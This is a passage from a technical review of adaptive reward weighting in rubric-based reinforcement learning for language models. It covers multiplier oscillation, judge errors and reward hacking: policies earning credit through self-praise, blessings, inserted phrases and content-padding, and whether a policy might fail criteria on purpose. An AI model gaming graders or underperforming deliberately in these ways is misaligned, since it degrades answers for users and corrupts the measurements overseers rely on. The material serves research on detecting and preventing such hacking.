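A related method replaces "improve whatever is worst" with a fixed requirement, such as explaining when to seek urgent care in at least 90% of answers. The trainer maximizes the rest of the reward plus a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, times the amount by which the pass rate exceeds 90%. (This λ has nothing to do with the λ in *Multi-Task GRPO*.) After each step it adds

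α(0.9 − pass rate)

to λ, which can't go below zero. The weight therefore grows while the policy violates the requirement and shrinks once the policy meets it, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Ideally, it settles at the smallest value that keeps the pass rate on target, leaving the policy free to improve elsewhere.

The multiplier λ accumulates over time, and a high target makes it slow to come down. Suppose the target is 90%, α is 0.5, and the pass rate stays at 70% for four steps, which adds 0.4 to λ. If the pass rate then jumps to 95%, each step removes only 0.025, so undoing the increase takes 16 steps.

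There is some evidence that multipliers help language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 with an adaptive multiplier that balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. The very small and very large fixed weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier. The test included only two moderate values, so a more careful search might have found a fixed weight that did as well.

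Multipliers also have a long record of oscillating. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that in simulated robot tasks, both the multiplier and the constraint violations oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. Engineers see the same pattern in badly tuned controllers that respond only to the accumulated error.

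### Convergence on average

The example of C and D is mathematically the game Matching Pennies. The trainer puts weight on a criterion, the policy picks one to meet, and the policy scores when it picks the criterion the trainer weighted. In the balanced solution, the trainer splits its weight equally between C and D, and the policy picks each with probability one half. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied a broad family of rules in which each side responds to its accumulated payoffs. It proved that in games like this, with very small steps, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The averages over time still approach the balanced solution.

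That is little help to a developer, who releases one checkpoint. In the cycle shown earlier, x averages 50%, but a run stopped at an arbitrary moment could leave it anywhere from 25% to 75%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises this as an objection to Lagrange multipliers, since averaging a large model's parameters isn't a practical way to recover the average policy. Choosing a saved checkpoint at random for each request would recover the average policy, but the developer would have to store and serve many checkpoints.

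Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, seek a method whose final policy is good. They start from a simple problem in which one side maximizes and the other minimizes a product of their variables. If both sides take plain gradient steps simultaneously, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²σ²) per step, where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the two sides interact. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step, or a factor of 12 over 500 steps.

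Their *optimistic* method first predicts where the policy and the multipliers are heading, then updates each from its old position using the prediction. They prove that the distance between the final policy and the best one shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, up to a fixed multiple. The theorem assumes that

- some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare,
- rewards are bounded,
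- the reference policy gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability, and
- each step finds the exact best policy for its own small subproblem, over all possible distributions of answers.

No one can meet the last condition with a neural network. For networks, Li and colleagues prove only that the policy converges to a region around the best policy. The region's size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of an answer. That probability is tiny for answers hundreds of tokens long, so the guarantee may be very loose in practice.

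The paper illustrates the method with a policy that chooses between two actions and may pick the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The step size is 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier. Plain updates keep oscillating, while optimistic ones settle. However, a linear approximation around the solution suggests that plain simultaneous updates would also settle if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24, because the penalty for drifting from the reference policy would then be strong enough to damp the oscillations.

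The test on a 7-billion-parameter language model has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues deliberately chose large steps that made the plain method unstable. There, the optimistic version met the safety requirement and scored higher on helpfulness. This shows that optimism makes training more tolerant of large steps, but not that a carefully tuned plain method would fail.

### A warning from satellite scheduling

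The most striking evidence against changing weights comes from outside language models. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (April 2026), Li trained an agent to divide a simulated satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams. The reward combined throughput, outages, switching, queues and fairness, and a separate program adjusted their weights to the traffic. On three unfamiliar traffic patterns, the agent achieved 342 megabits per second with nearly constant weights. Weights tuned to each pattern, which changed about every 198 steps, gave 103, with a standard deviation of 97 across runs.

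The obvious fixes did not help. Allowing at most one change per 1,000 steps, with gradual transitions, lowered the result from 83 to 35 megabits per second. Clipping the weights gave 245, but with a standard deviation of 204, which is too erratic to count as an improvement.

Li concludes that stable weights matter more than good ones. The main comparison doesn't isolate stability, though, because the weights also had very different values. The weight on the switching penalty stayed between 0.004 and 0.042 in the nearly constant version but was as high as 0.96 in the tuned one. On familiar traffic patterns, a small neural network that changed the weights about five times per run did slightly better than fixed weights, with 358 megabits per second against 331. That difference may be chance, since there were only three runs each and the standard deviations were above 40, but there is no sign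 that changing the weights hurt performance.

The proposed cause also applies only partly to GRPO. The satellite agent learned with PPO, which trains a second network to predict future rewards, and every change in the weights makes those predictions out of date. GRPO has no such network and compares answers that the trainer has just scored with the same weights. The satellite weights also followed the traffic rather than the agent's weaknesses, so this is not an example of the feedback loop between C and D. The satellite result does show that frequent, large changes in a reward can coincide with disastrous results, and that smoothing the changes may not fix the problem.

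### How well the remedies work

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running total of violations with a moving average, so that bad results early in training don't inflate the multiplier for the rest of the run. In the example of C and D, shrinking the stored log-weight slightly at every step would turn the circle into an inward spiral.

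The regularization that Ramesh and colleagues tested does the same thing by shrinking every ξₖ towards zero. With strong shrinkage, the three-task run no longer collapsed onto one task. Its worst-task accuracy was similar to the version that counts improvement, and its average accuracy was higher, mostly because of the easy Countdown task. With nine tasks, the same strength pushed worst-task accuracy below DAPO's, because a fading weight stays high only while the failures continue, so strong shrinkage pulls all the weights back towards equality. A milder setting beat the baselines but not the best version that counts improvement.

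Regularization also has theoretical support. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two earlier methods that regularize the multipliers have proofs that the final policy converges under certain assumptions.

In the undamped example, slowing the weight updates doesn't shrink the policy's swings. With α at a tenth of η, the weight on C peaks at 68% instead of 93%, but x still moves from 25% to 75%, only more slowly, so a short run may end before the first reversal. Slower weights do help when something else damps the loop, such as the drift penalty in the two-action problem, but they also delay corrections. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs often require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which can leave the requirement violated for many updates.

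Limiting a weight stops it from building up a long backlog of past failures. But if C and D have equal base weights, even a tight limit does not weaken the push under GRPO, because a weight ratio of 1.01 has the same effect there as a ratio of 10. If the base weights differ and the limit preserves their order, the swings stop. The policy then drifts towards meeting the more important criterion and failing the other, which may or may not be acceptable.

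*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that simply clipping the multiplier worked better than squeezing it into the range from −1 to 1 with a smooth curve. The curve is almost flat near its ends, so the multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met the requirement.

**Reacting to the trend.** Stooke and colleagues added a term for the current violation to the accumulated total, which damped the oscillations in their robot tasks. Optimism works in much the same way. In their language-model test, Li and colleagues replaced the latest violation g with 2g minus the previous one. If the violation falls from 20 points to 10, the result is zero, so the multiplier stops growing before the policy reaches the target. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) notes that most existing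 theory covers methods in which both the policy and the multipliers are optimistic, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), and so doesn't directly apply when only the multipliers are.

This remedy fits the cause of the circling better than the others, because it removes the lag between failures and weights without pulling the weights towards equality. But it is sensitive to noise. If two measurements have independent errors of equal size, the corrected value has an error about 2.2 times as large, which is a drawback when pass rates come from a handful of answers. Tuning also gets harder with several requirements. In a robot task with more than one requirement, *LOCU* (2026) found that a controller of the kind Stooke and colleagues propose was reasonably stable only in a narrow range of settings. A rubric with ten competing criteria could be even harder to tune.

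*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average violation is above zero. Past violations don't accumulate into a larger penalty, so they can't push the policy past the target. The penalty still switches on and off abruptly, so large steps could make the policy move back and forth across the boundary.

**Choosing a checkpoint.** A developer can also accept some oscillation and stop at a good moment. In the cycle between C and D, x passes through one half twice, and a checkpoint saved at either point is balanced even though the run never settles. Ramesh and colleagues did something similar when they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, on science questions. Several of the baselines peaked on their worst task and then declined, so the researchers compared each method at its best step. To estimate the chosen checkpoint's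 quality fairly, the developer needs to choose it using one set of prompts and test it on another, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

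## Reward exploitation when weight follows failure

An adaptive scheme calculates its weights from a judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes affect the weights as well as the rewards. A criterion the policy has mastered keeps too much weight if the judge wrongly denies credit, and one the policy still fails loses weight too early if the judge wrongly grants it. Training might also teach the policy to fail a criterion so that its weight stays high, though GRPO does little to reward this.

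### How judge errors change the weights

Let h be the share of answers that really miss a criterion. If the judge wrongly fails a share f of the answers that meet it, and wrongly passes a share g of those that miss it, the measured shortfall is

h(1 − g) + (1 − h)f

For a mastered criterion, h is 0 and the measured shortfall is f. Suppose the policy has mastered two criteria with equal base weights, and the judge wrongly fails 30% of answers on the first and 5% on the second. The squared-shortfall rule in *Focal Reward* then gives the first (0.30/0.05)² = 36 times the weight of the second, and the additive rule gives it six times the weight, even though the policy has nothing left to learn on either.

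The table shows weights under the squared rule, relative to a correctly judged criterion that half the answers meet.

| True state of the criterion | Judge's error | Measured shortfall | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | wrongly fails 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mastered | wrongly fails 30% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Never met | none | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Never met | wrongly passes 5% | 0.95 | 3.61 |
| Never met | wrongly passes 70% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
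| Never met | wrongly passes 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The second and fifth rows get the same weight because their pass rates are the same, even though the policy always meets one criterion and never meets the other. The first row is more encouraging, because the squared rule gives almost no weight to a low rate of wrongful failures.

If the judge wrongly fails answers at random, the extra weight mostly amplifies noise, but if its errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn to get passing grades without improving its answers. A badly written criterion has the same effect even when the judge applies it correctly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, an injury in young children. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", so a good answer that mentions loose ligaments fails. A failure-based rule would give this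 criterion more weight until the policy learned to insert the phrase.

Wrongly granted credit has a different effect over time. Suppose no answer meets a criterion, but some answers use a trick that earns credit for it. When 5% of answers use the trick, the criterion still has 3.61 times the reference weight, so training strongly reinforces the trick. When 95% use it, the weight is close to zero. The rule therefore helps the trick spread at first and stops reinforcing it later, when the criterion appears to be met and no longer attracts attention. Fixed weights can have a similar result, because a criterion that every answer appears to meet cancels out of the update.

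The first problem is well known in boosting, an older machine-learning technique. AdaBoost, from the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and gives more weight to the examples that the latest one got wrong. A mislabelled example keeps looking wrong, so its weight keeps growing. If each classifier has a weighted error of 30%, that weight can grow by a factor of 2.3 per round relative to the weight of an example that every classifier gets right, or by a factor of about 69 after five rounds. Weights that accumulate past failures resemble boosting most closely. *Focal Reward* recalculates its weights for every group, so an error can't build up this way, but a consistent error will recur.

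### Would a policy hold back?

Even when failing a criterion raises its weight, GRPO doesn't reward a policy for failing now to earn more later. All the answers in a rollout group share the same weights, so if two answers differ only on criterion k, the one that meets it earns wₖ more. Failing on purpose can raise wₖ, but the increase goes to the answers that meet the criterion.

Suppose four of eight answers meet the criterion and its weight is 1 minus the pass rate, or 0.5. Each of the four scores 0.25 points above the group average on this criterion. If the model deliberately fails the criterion in one of them, the weight rises to 0.625. That answer now scores 0.23 points below average, while the three that still meet the criterion score 0.39 above.

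If the trainer calculated the weight from a single answer with a graded score s between 0 and 1, the additive rule would give a reward of s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5. If a group of two or more answers shares the weight instead, and there is only one criterion, raising an answer's score never lowers its reward relative to the group's average.

A policy could also deliberately underperform on every answer in a group. This would earn nothing at the current step, because the advantages in a group always average zero. GRPO also gives an answer no credit for higher weights at later steps. Underperforming on every answer could still prevent learning, because the trainer would have no successful answer to reinforce, but this is equally true with fixed weights.

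This argument rests on the mathematics of GRPO. The main experiments on *Focal Reward*, POW3R and *MetaRubric* do not test whether policies hold back. A test could compare how often a policy meets a criterion unprompted with how often it does so when asked directly, and check whether the gap grows under adaptive weights. A gap alone would be weak evidence of holding back, since the untrained model in *RuACT* also did far better on dead criteria when given hints.

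### Credit for missing content

Judges sometimes give credit for things that answers don't contain. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask for the patient's location. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

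*MetaRubric* tested how common this is with 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. One removed everything needed to meet the criterion and kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed the generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the edited answers, and the table shows how many still received credit.

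| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The newer judge was more sensitive to the missing content, but it still upheld more than two thirds of the awards. The test included only criteria that had already received credit, so these figures are not overall error rates. They would be too high if GPT-5.5 sometimes left part of the required content in place.

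Wrongly crediting one answer for a criterion can reverse an update. In the four-answer example, only answer 1 asks for the user's location (criterion C). Suppose answer 2 mentions regional guidelines and wrongly gets credit for C. With equal weights, its reward rises to 3 while the others stay at 2. Answer 2's advantage is then +1.73, while answer 1, which does ask for the location, gets −0.58.

The squared-shortfall rule partly corrects this. The measured shortfall is 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D, so C gets four times D's weight. The advantages become +0.70 for answer 1 and +1.26 for answer 2. Training no longer discourages answer 1, which asks, but answer 2, which only appears to ask, still ranks first.

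To reduce false credit, the *MetaRubric* judge gives three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion:

- *satisfaction*, whether the answer meets the requirement,
- *coverage*, whether it contains the required information or action, and
- *support*, whether the available evidence backs it up.

The criterion receives the lowest of the three scores. For example, an answer that gives the wrong sample size covers the topic but fails a criterion that requires the correct number. A small separate model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's response, which tests whether the response contains the information.

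Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on the dental X-ray benchmark. Each configuration had one training run, so this is modest evidence that the checks help. Taking the minimum score can also wrongly fail good answers. If each score independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good answer, the minimum would wrongly fail it 14% of the time. Under the squared rule, a mastered criterion would then get about eight times as much weight as it would with a single check, before rescaling. *MetaRubric* avoids this effect on the weights by measuring failures in a separate grading pass.

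### Errors grow as the policy learns

A judge's error rate at the start of training can be a poor guide to its error rate later. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with fixed weights. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and compared both judges' verdicts with those of three frontier models.

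Before training, both judges erred in the policy's favour more often than against it. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly granted credit in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly denied it in 4.4%, so the average measured shortfall was about 15 percentage points too low. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the importance-weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

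If a developer knew f and g for a criterion, they could calculate the true shortfall as (measured shortfall − f)/(1 − f − g). But because the error rates rise, a correction based on one audit at the start would soon be out of date.

Errors distort the weights only when their proportional size varies between criteria, because an equal proportional error on every criterion would cancel when the trainer compared them. In about a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Such criteria may therefore look closer to completion than simple ones and lose weight too soon.

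### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

Better judging doesn't help when the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, overall quality by 1.02 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges without a rubric also preferred the base model in the other three main runs, although by a smaller margin in the science run with the strong judge.

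The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Criteria that require some content to be present held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of a fault held 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a different mix of criteria.

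A failure-based rule would probably make the imbalance worse at first, because the untrained model failed the presence criteria more often. Applying the squared rule to the two average shortfalls cuts the share of the weight on correctness and faults from about 9% to 4%. This is a rough estimate, since a real scheme would calculate a weight for each criterion. A weighting rule also can't raise the weight of a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain.

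One way to find requirements missing from a rubric is to attack it before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, prompt a language model to write flawed answers that receive full marks, then to repair the rubric so that those answers lose points. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the capital. Up to seven rounds of repair raised the rubrics' agreement with known preferences between pairs of answers to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative.

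### Planting a known flaw

In ordinary training, several judge errors occur together and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, an environment built to study one known flaw at a time. One judge scores an answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects an irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a specific output format.

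Qwen3-4B was trained with each bonus on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. When the model exploited the self-praise bonus, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Some flaws took much longer to exploit than others. On HealthBench, exploitation began around step 68 for blessings and step 460 for self-praise. A feature tended to spread early if successful and unsuccessful answers used it about equally often in the first 60 steps, and late if it appeared mainly in unsuccessful answers. This suggests that flaws are easiest to find when exploiting them doesn't interfere with the task, although six runs are a small sample.

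Wang and colleagues also varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0. The flaws that were slow to emerge remained slow, and the format feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% prevalence at every bonus size. Raising a flawed criterion's weight is similar to raising the bonus, so a moderate change in weight may make little difference once a trick has started to spread. But the comparison is loose, because the CHERRL bonus is constant, while a failure-based weight shrinks as more answers earn credit.

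### Adaptive weights with a flawed judge

Mahmoud and colleagues and CHERRL both used fixed weights in their training runs. These runs show how judges and rubrics fail, but any conclusion drawn from them about adaptive weights is an inference.

The *Rubric Dropout* experiments test this more directly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training. The table compares fixed weights with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. All rows except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600.

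| Measure | Fixed weights | POW3R |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Average score from the stronger judge | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Criteria that only the training judge passed | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| Gap between the two judges' scores | 40.3 points | 40.2 points |

POW3R did slightly worse on the first three measures, and its score from the stronger judge was lower at every checkpoint compared in that period. This is possibly because it gives the most weight to criteria that half the answers pass, and a trick also spreads fastest at that pass rate.

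The evidence is weak, though. Each column comes from one training run, and in another part of the study, two runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same settings differed by 3.1 points. Yang and colleagues also used a simplified POW3R without categories or smoothing, so its weights could change more abruptly than in the original. Because POW3R bases its weights on disagreement, the test provides little evidence about failure-based rules such as the one in *Focal Reward*.

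### Dropping criteria at random

As a defence, Yang and colleagues propose leaving a random subset of the rubric's criteria, typically 30–50%, out of the reward at each step. At least three criteria remain, and all answers in a group are scored on the same ones. A trick that works on only one criterion then raises the reward only at steps that include that criterion.

If the trainer drops each criterion with probability d, an answer's expected lead over its group average shrinks by a factor of 1 − d before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The variance of that lead is

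d(1 − d) Σₖ wₖ²(sᵢₖ − pₖ)²

where wₖ is the criterion's weight, sᵢₖ is the answer's verdict and pₖ is the group's pass rate. Suppose one answer leads by 2.5 points because it meets a single criterion with weight 5 and a pass rate of 50%. Another leads by the same amount because it meets five such criteria with weight 1 each. With d = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 1.25, but the standard deviation is 1.25 for the first answer and only 0.56 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, and do not claim to have proved it.

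Late in training, dropout of 50% of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical task and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science task. Dropping 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the reported medical score rose from 23.2% to 26.2% with dropout, but a second dropout run scored only 23.1%. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

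Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria overlap completely, independent 50% dropout removes all of them only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the six reported comparisons, although an earlier pair of runs for one of those comparisons favoured independent dropout.

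Dropout could work poorly with adaptive weights. In the role-play example from *Focal Reward*, adaptive weighting gave one neglected requirement 78% of the total weight. With 50% dropout, that requirement would be missing from the reward in half the steps, which would weaken the incentive to meet it as well as the incentive to exploit it. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R as a replacement for dropout and did not combine the two.

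### Requiring criteria to hold together

ProRubric, the grouping method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, divides each rubric into two to five dimensions, such as the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Editing the untrained model's answers to recommend an unnecessary high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. A developer using adaptive weights could make similar edits at each checkpoint to check whether they raise the reward under the current weights.

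The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score over three training runs on physician-written criteria that training did not use. The untrained model scored 54.1.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different fixed weights | 25.3 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure conditions | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension | 36.3 |
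| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 |

Changing the fixed weights did not help, which suggests that adjusting the weights inside a sum may not fix the main problem. Partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule, so that rule doesn't seem essential. None of these versions grades each criterion separately and then adds up the grades. This is a problem for adaptive weighting, which needs a separate measurement for each criterion or group.

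ProRubric reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Answers can still score higher by covering more dimensions, and they grew to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. ProRubric also has the judge give one verdict on several requirements combined, and the most common single error in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues was passing an answer that met only part of a combined requirement. If a judge makes that error often, the measured shortfall will be small, and a failure-based rule will reduce the weight of the whole dimension.

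### Measuring shortfalls with a better judge

A trainer needs verdicts on every answer to calculate rewards, but can estimate shortfalls from a sample. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so also using it on one answer in 40 would raise the grading bill by about half.

Better measurements don't fix the reward, and they can make it worse. Suppose the policy fails a criterion 90% of the time according to the stronger judge, but the training judge passes almost every answer. A failure-based rule would raise the criterion's weight even though the training judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. When the judges disagree this much, it makes more sense to rewrite the criterion or remove it from the reward until the training judge can grade it.

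Repeated verdicts from one judge, as in *RAR^2*, can reveal only whether the judge is inconsistent, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time will look reliable. When a program can check a requirement, Yu and colleagues extract the relevant value from the answer and verify it without a judge. A program can also check most of the criteria in *CompoWorld*, so its failure-based weights are less exposed to judge errors.

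Yazdani and colleagues weight verdicts by how well they indicate an answer's overall quality. A model reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts how hard the criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. A criterion that good answers often fail would therefore not gain weight merely because its pass rate is low, provided the model predicts that it separates answers poorly. In their study, the method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO, while POW3R scored 0.9 points higher.

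### Caps, held-out criteria and early stopping

A cap limits how much a wrong measurement can change the weights. The errors that produced a ratio of 36 under the squared rule could produce at most 1.44 with the limits in *MetaRubric* and 2.24 with those in POW3R. But a cap also restricts useful changes. In the role-play example, the neglected requirement gained about six times as much weight relative to the others, which neither set of limits would allow. Caps also don't reduce the exploitation that occurs with fixed weights.

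Held-out criteria can reveal exploitation if they differ in kind from the training criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on broader physician-written criteria showed a decline that scores on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria did not, although the model had trained on neither set. The results also depended on the judge. On nearly half of the physician-written criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers from the trained model that an outside judge failed. Held-out criteria are no longer an independent check once they influence the weights, because they are then part of training.

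A developer can also stop training before exploitation dominates. In the fixed-weight science run of *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% late in training. With 50% dropout, the late average was 57.4%, still well below that peak, so finding a good stopping point may matter more than choosing between fixed weights and dropout.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to choose the stopping point without a stronger judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' rubric scores. But with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, while judges without a rubric preferred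 the untrained model. The measure therefore can't detect a decline in qualities that the rubric leaves out.
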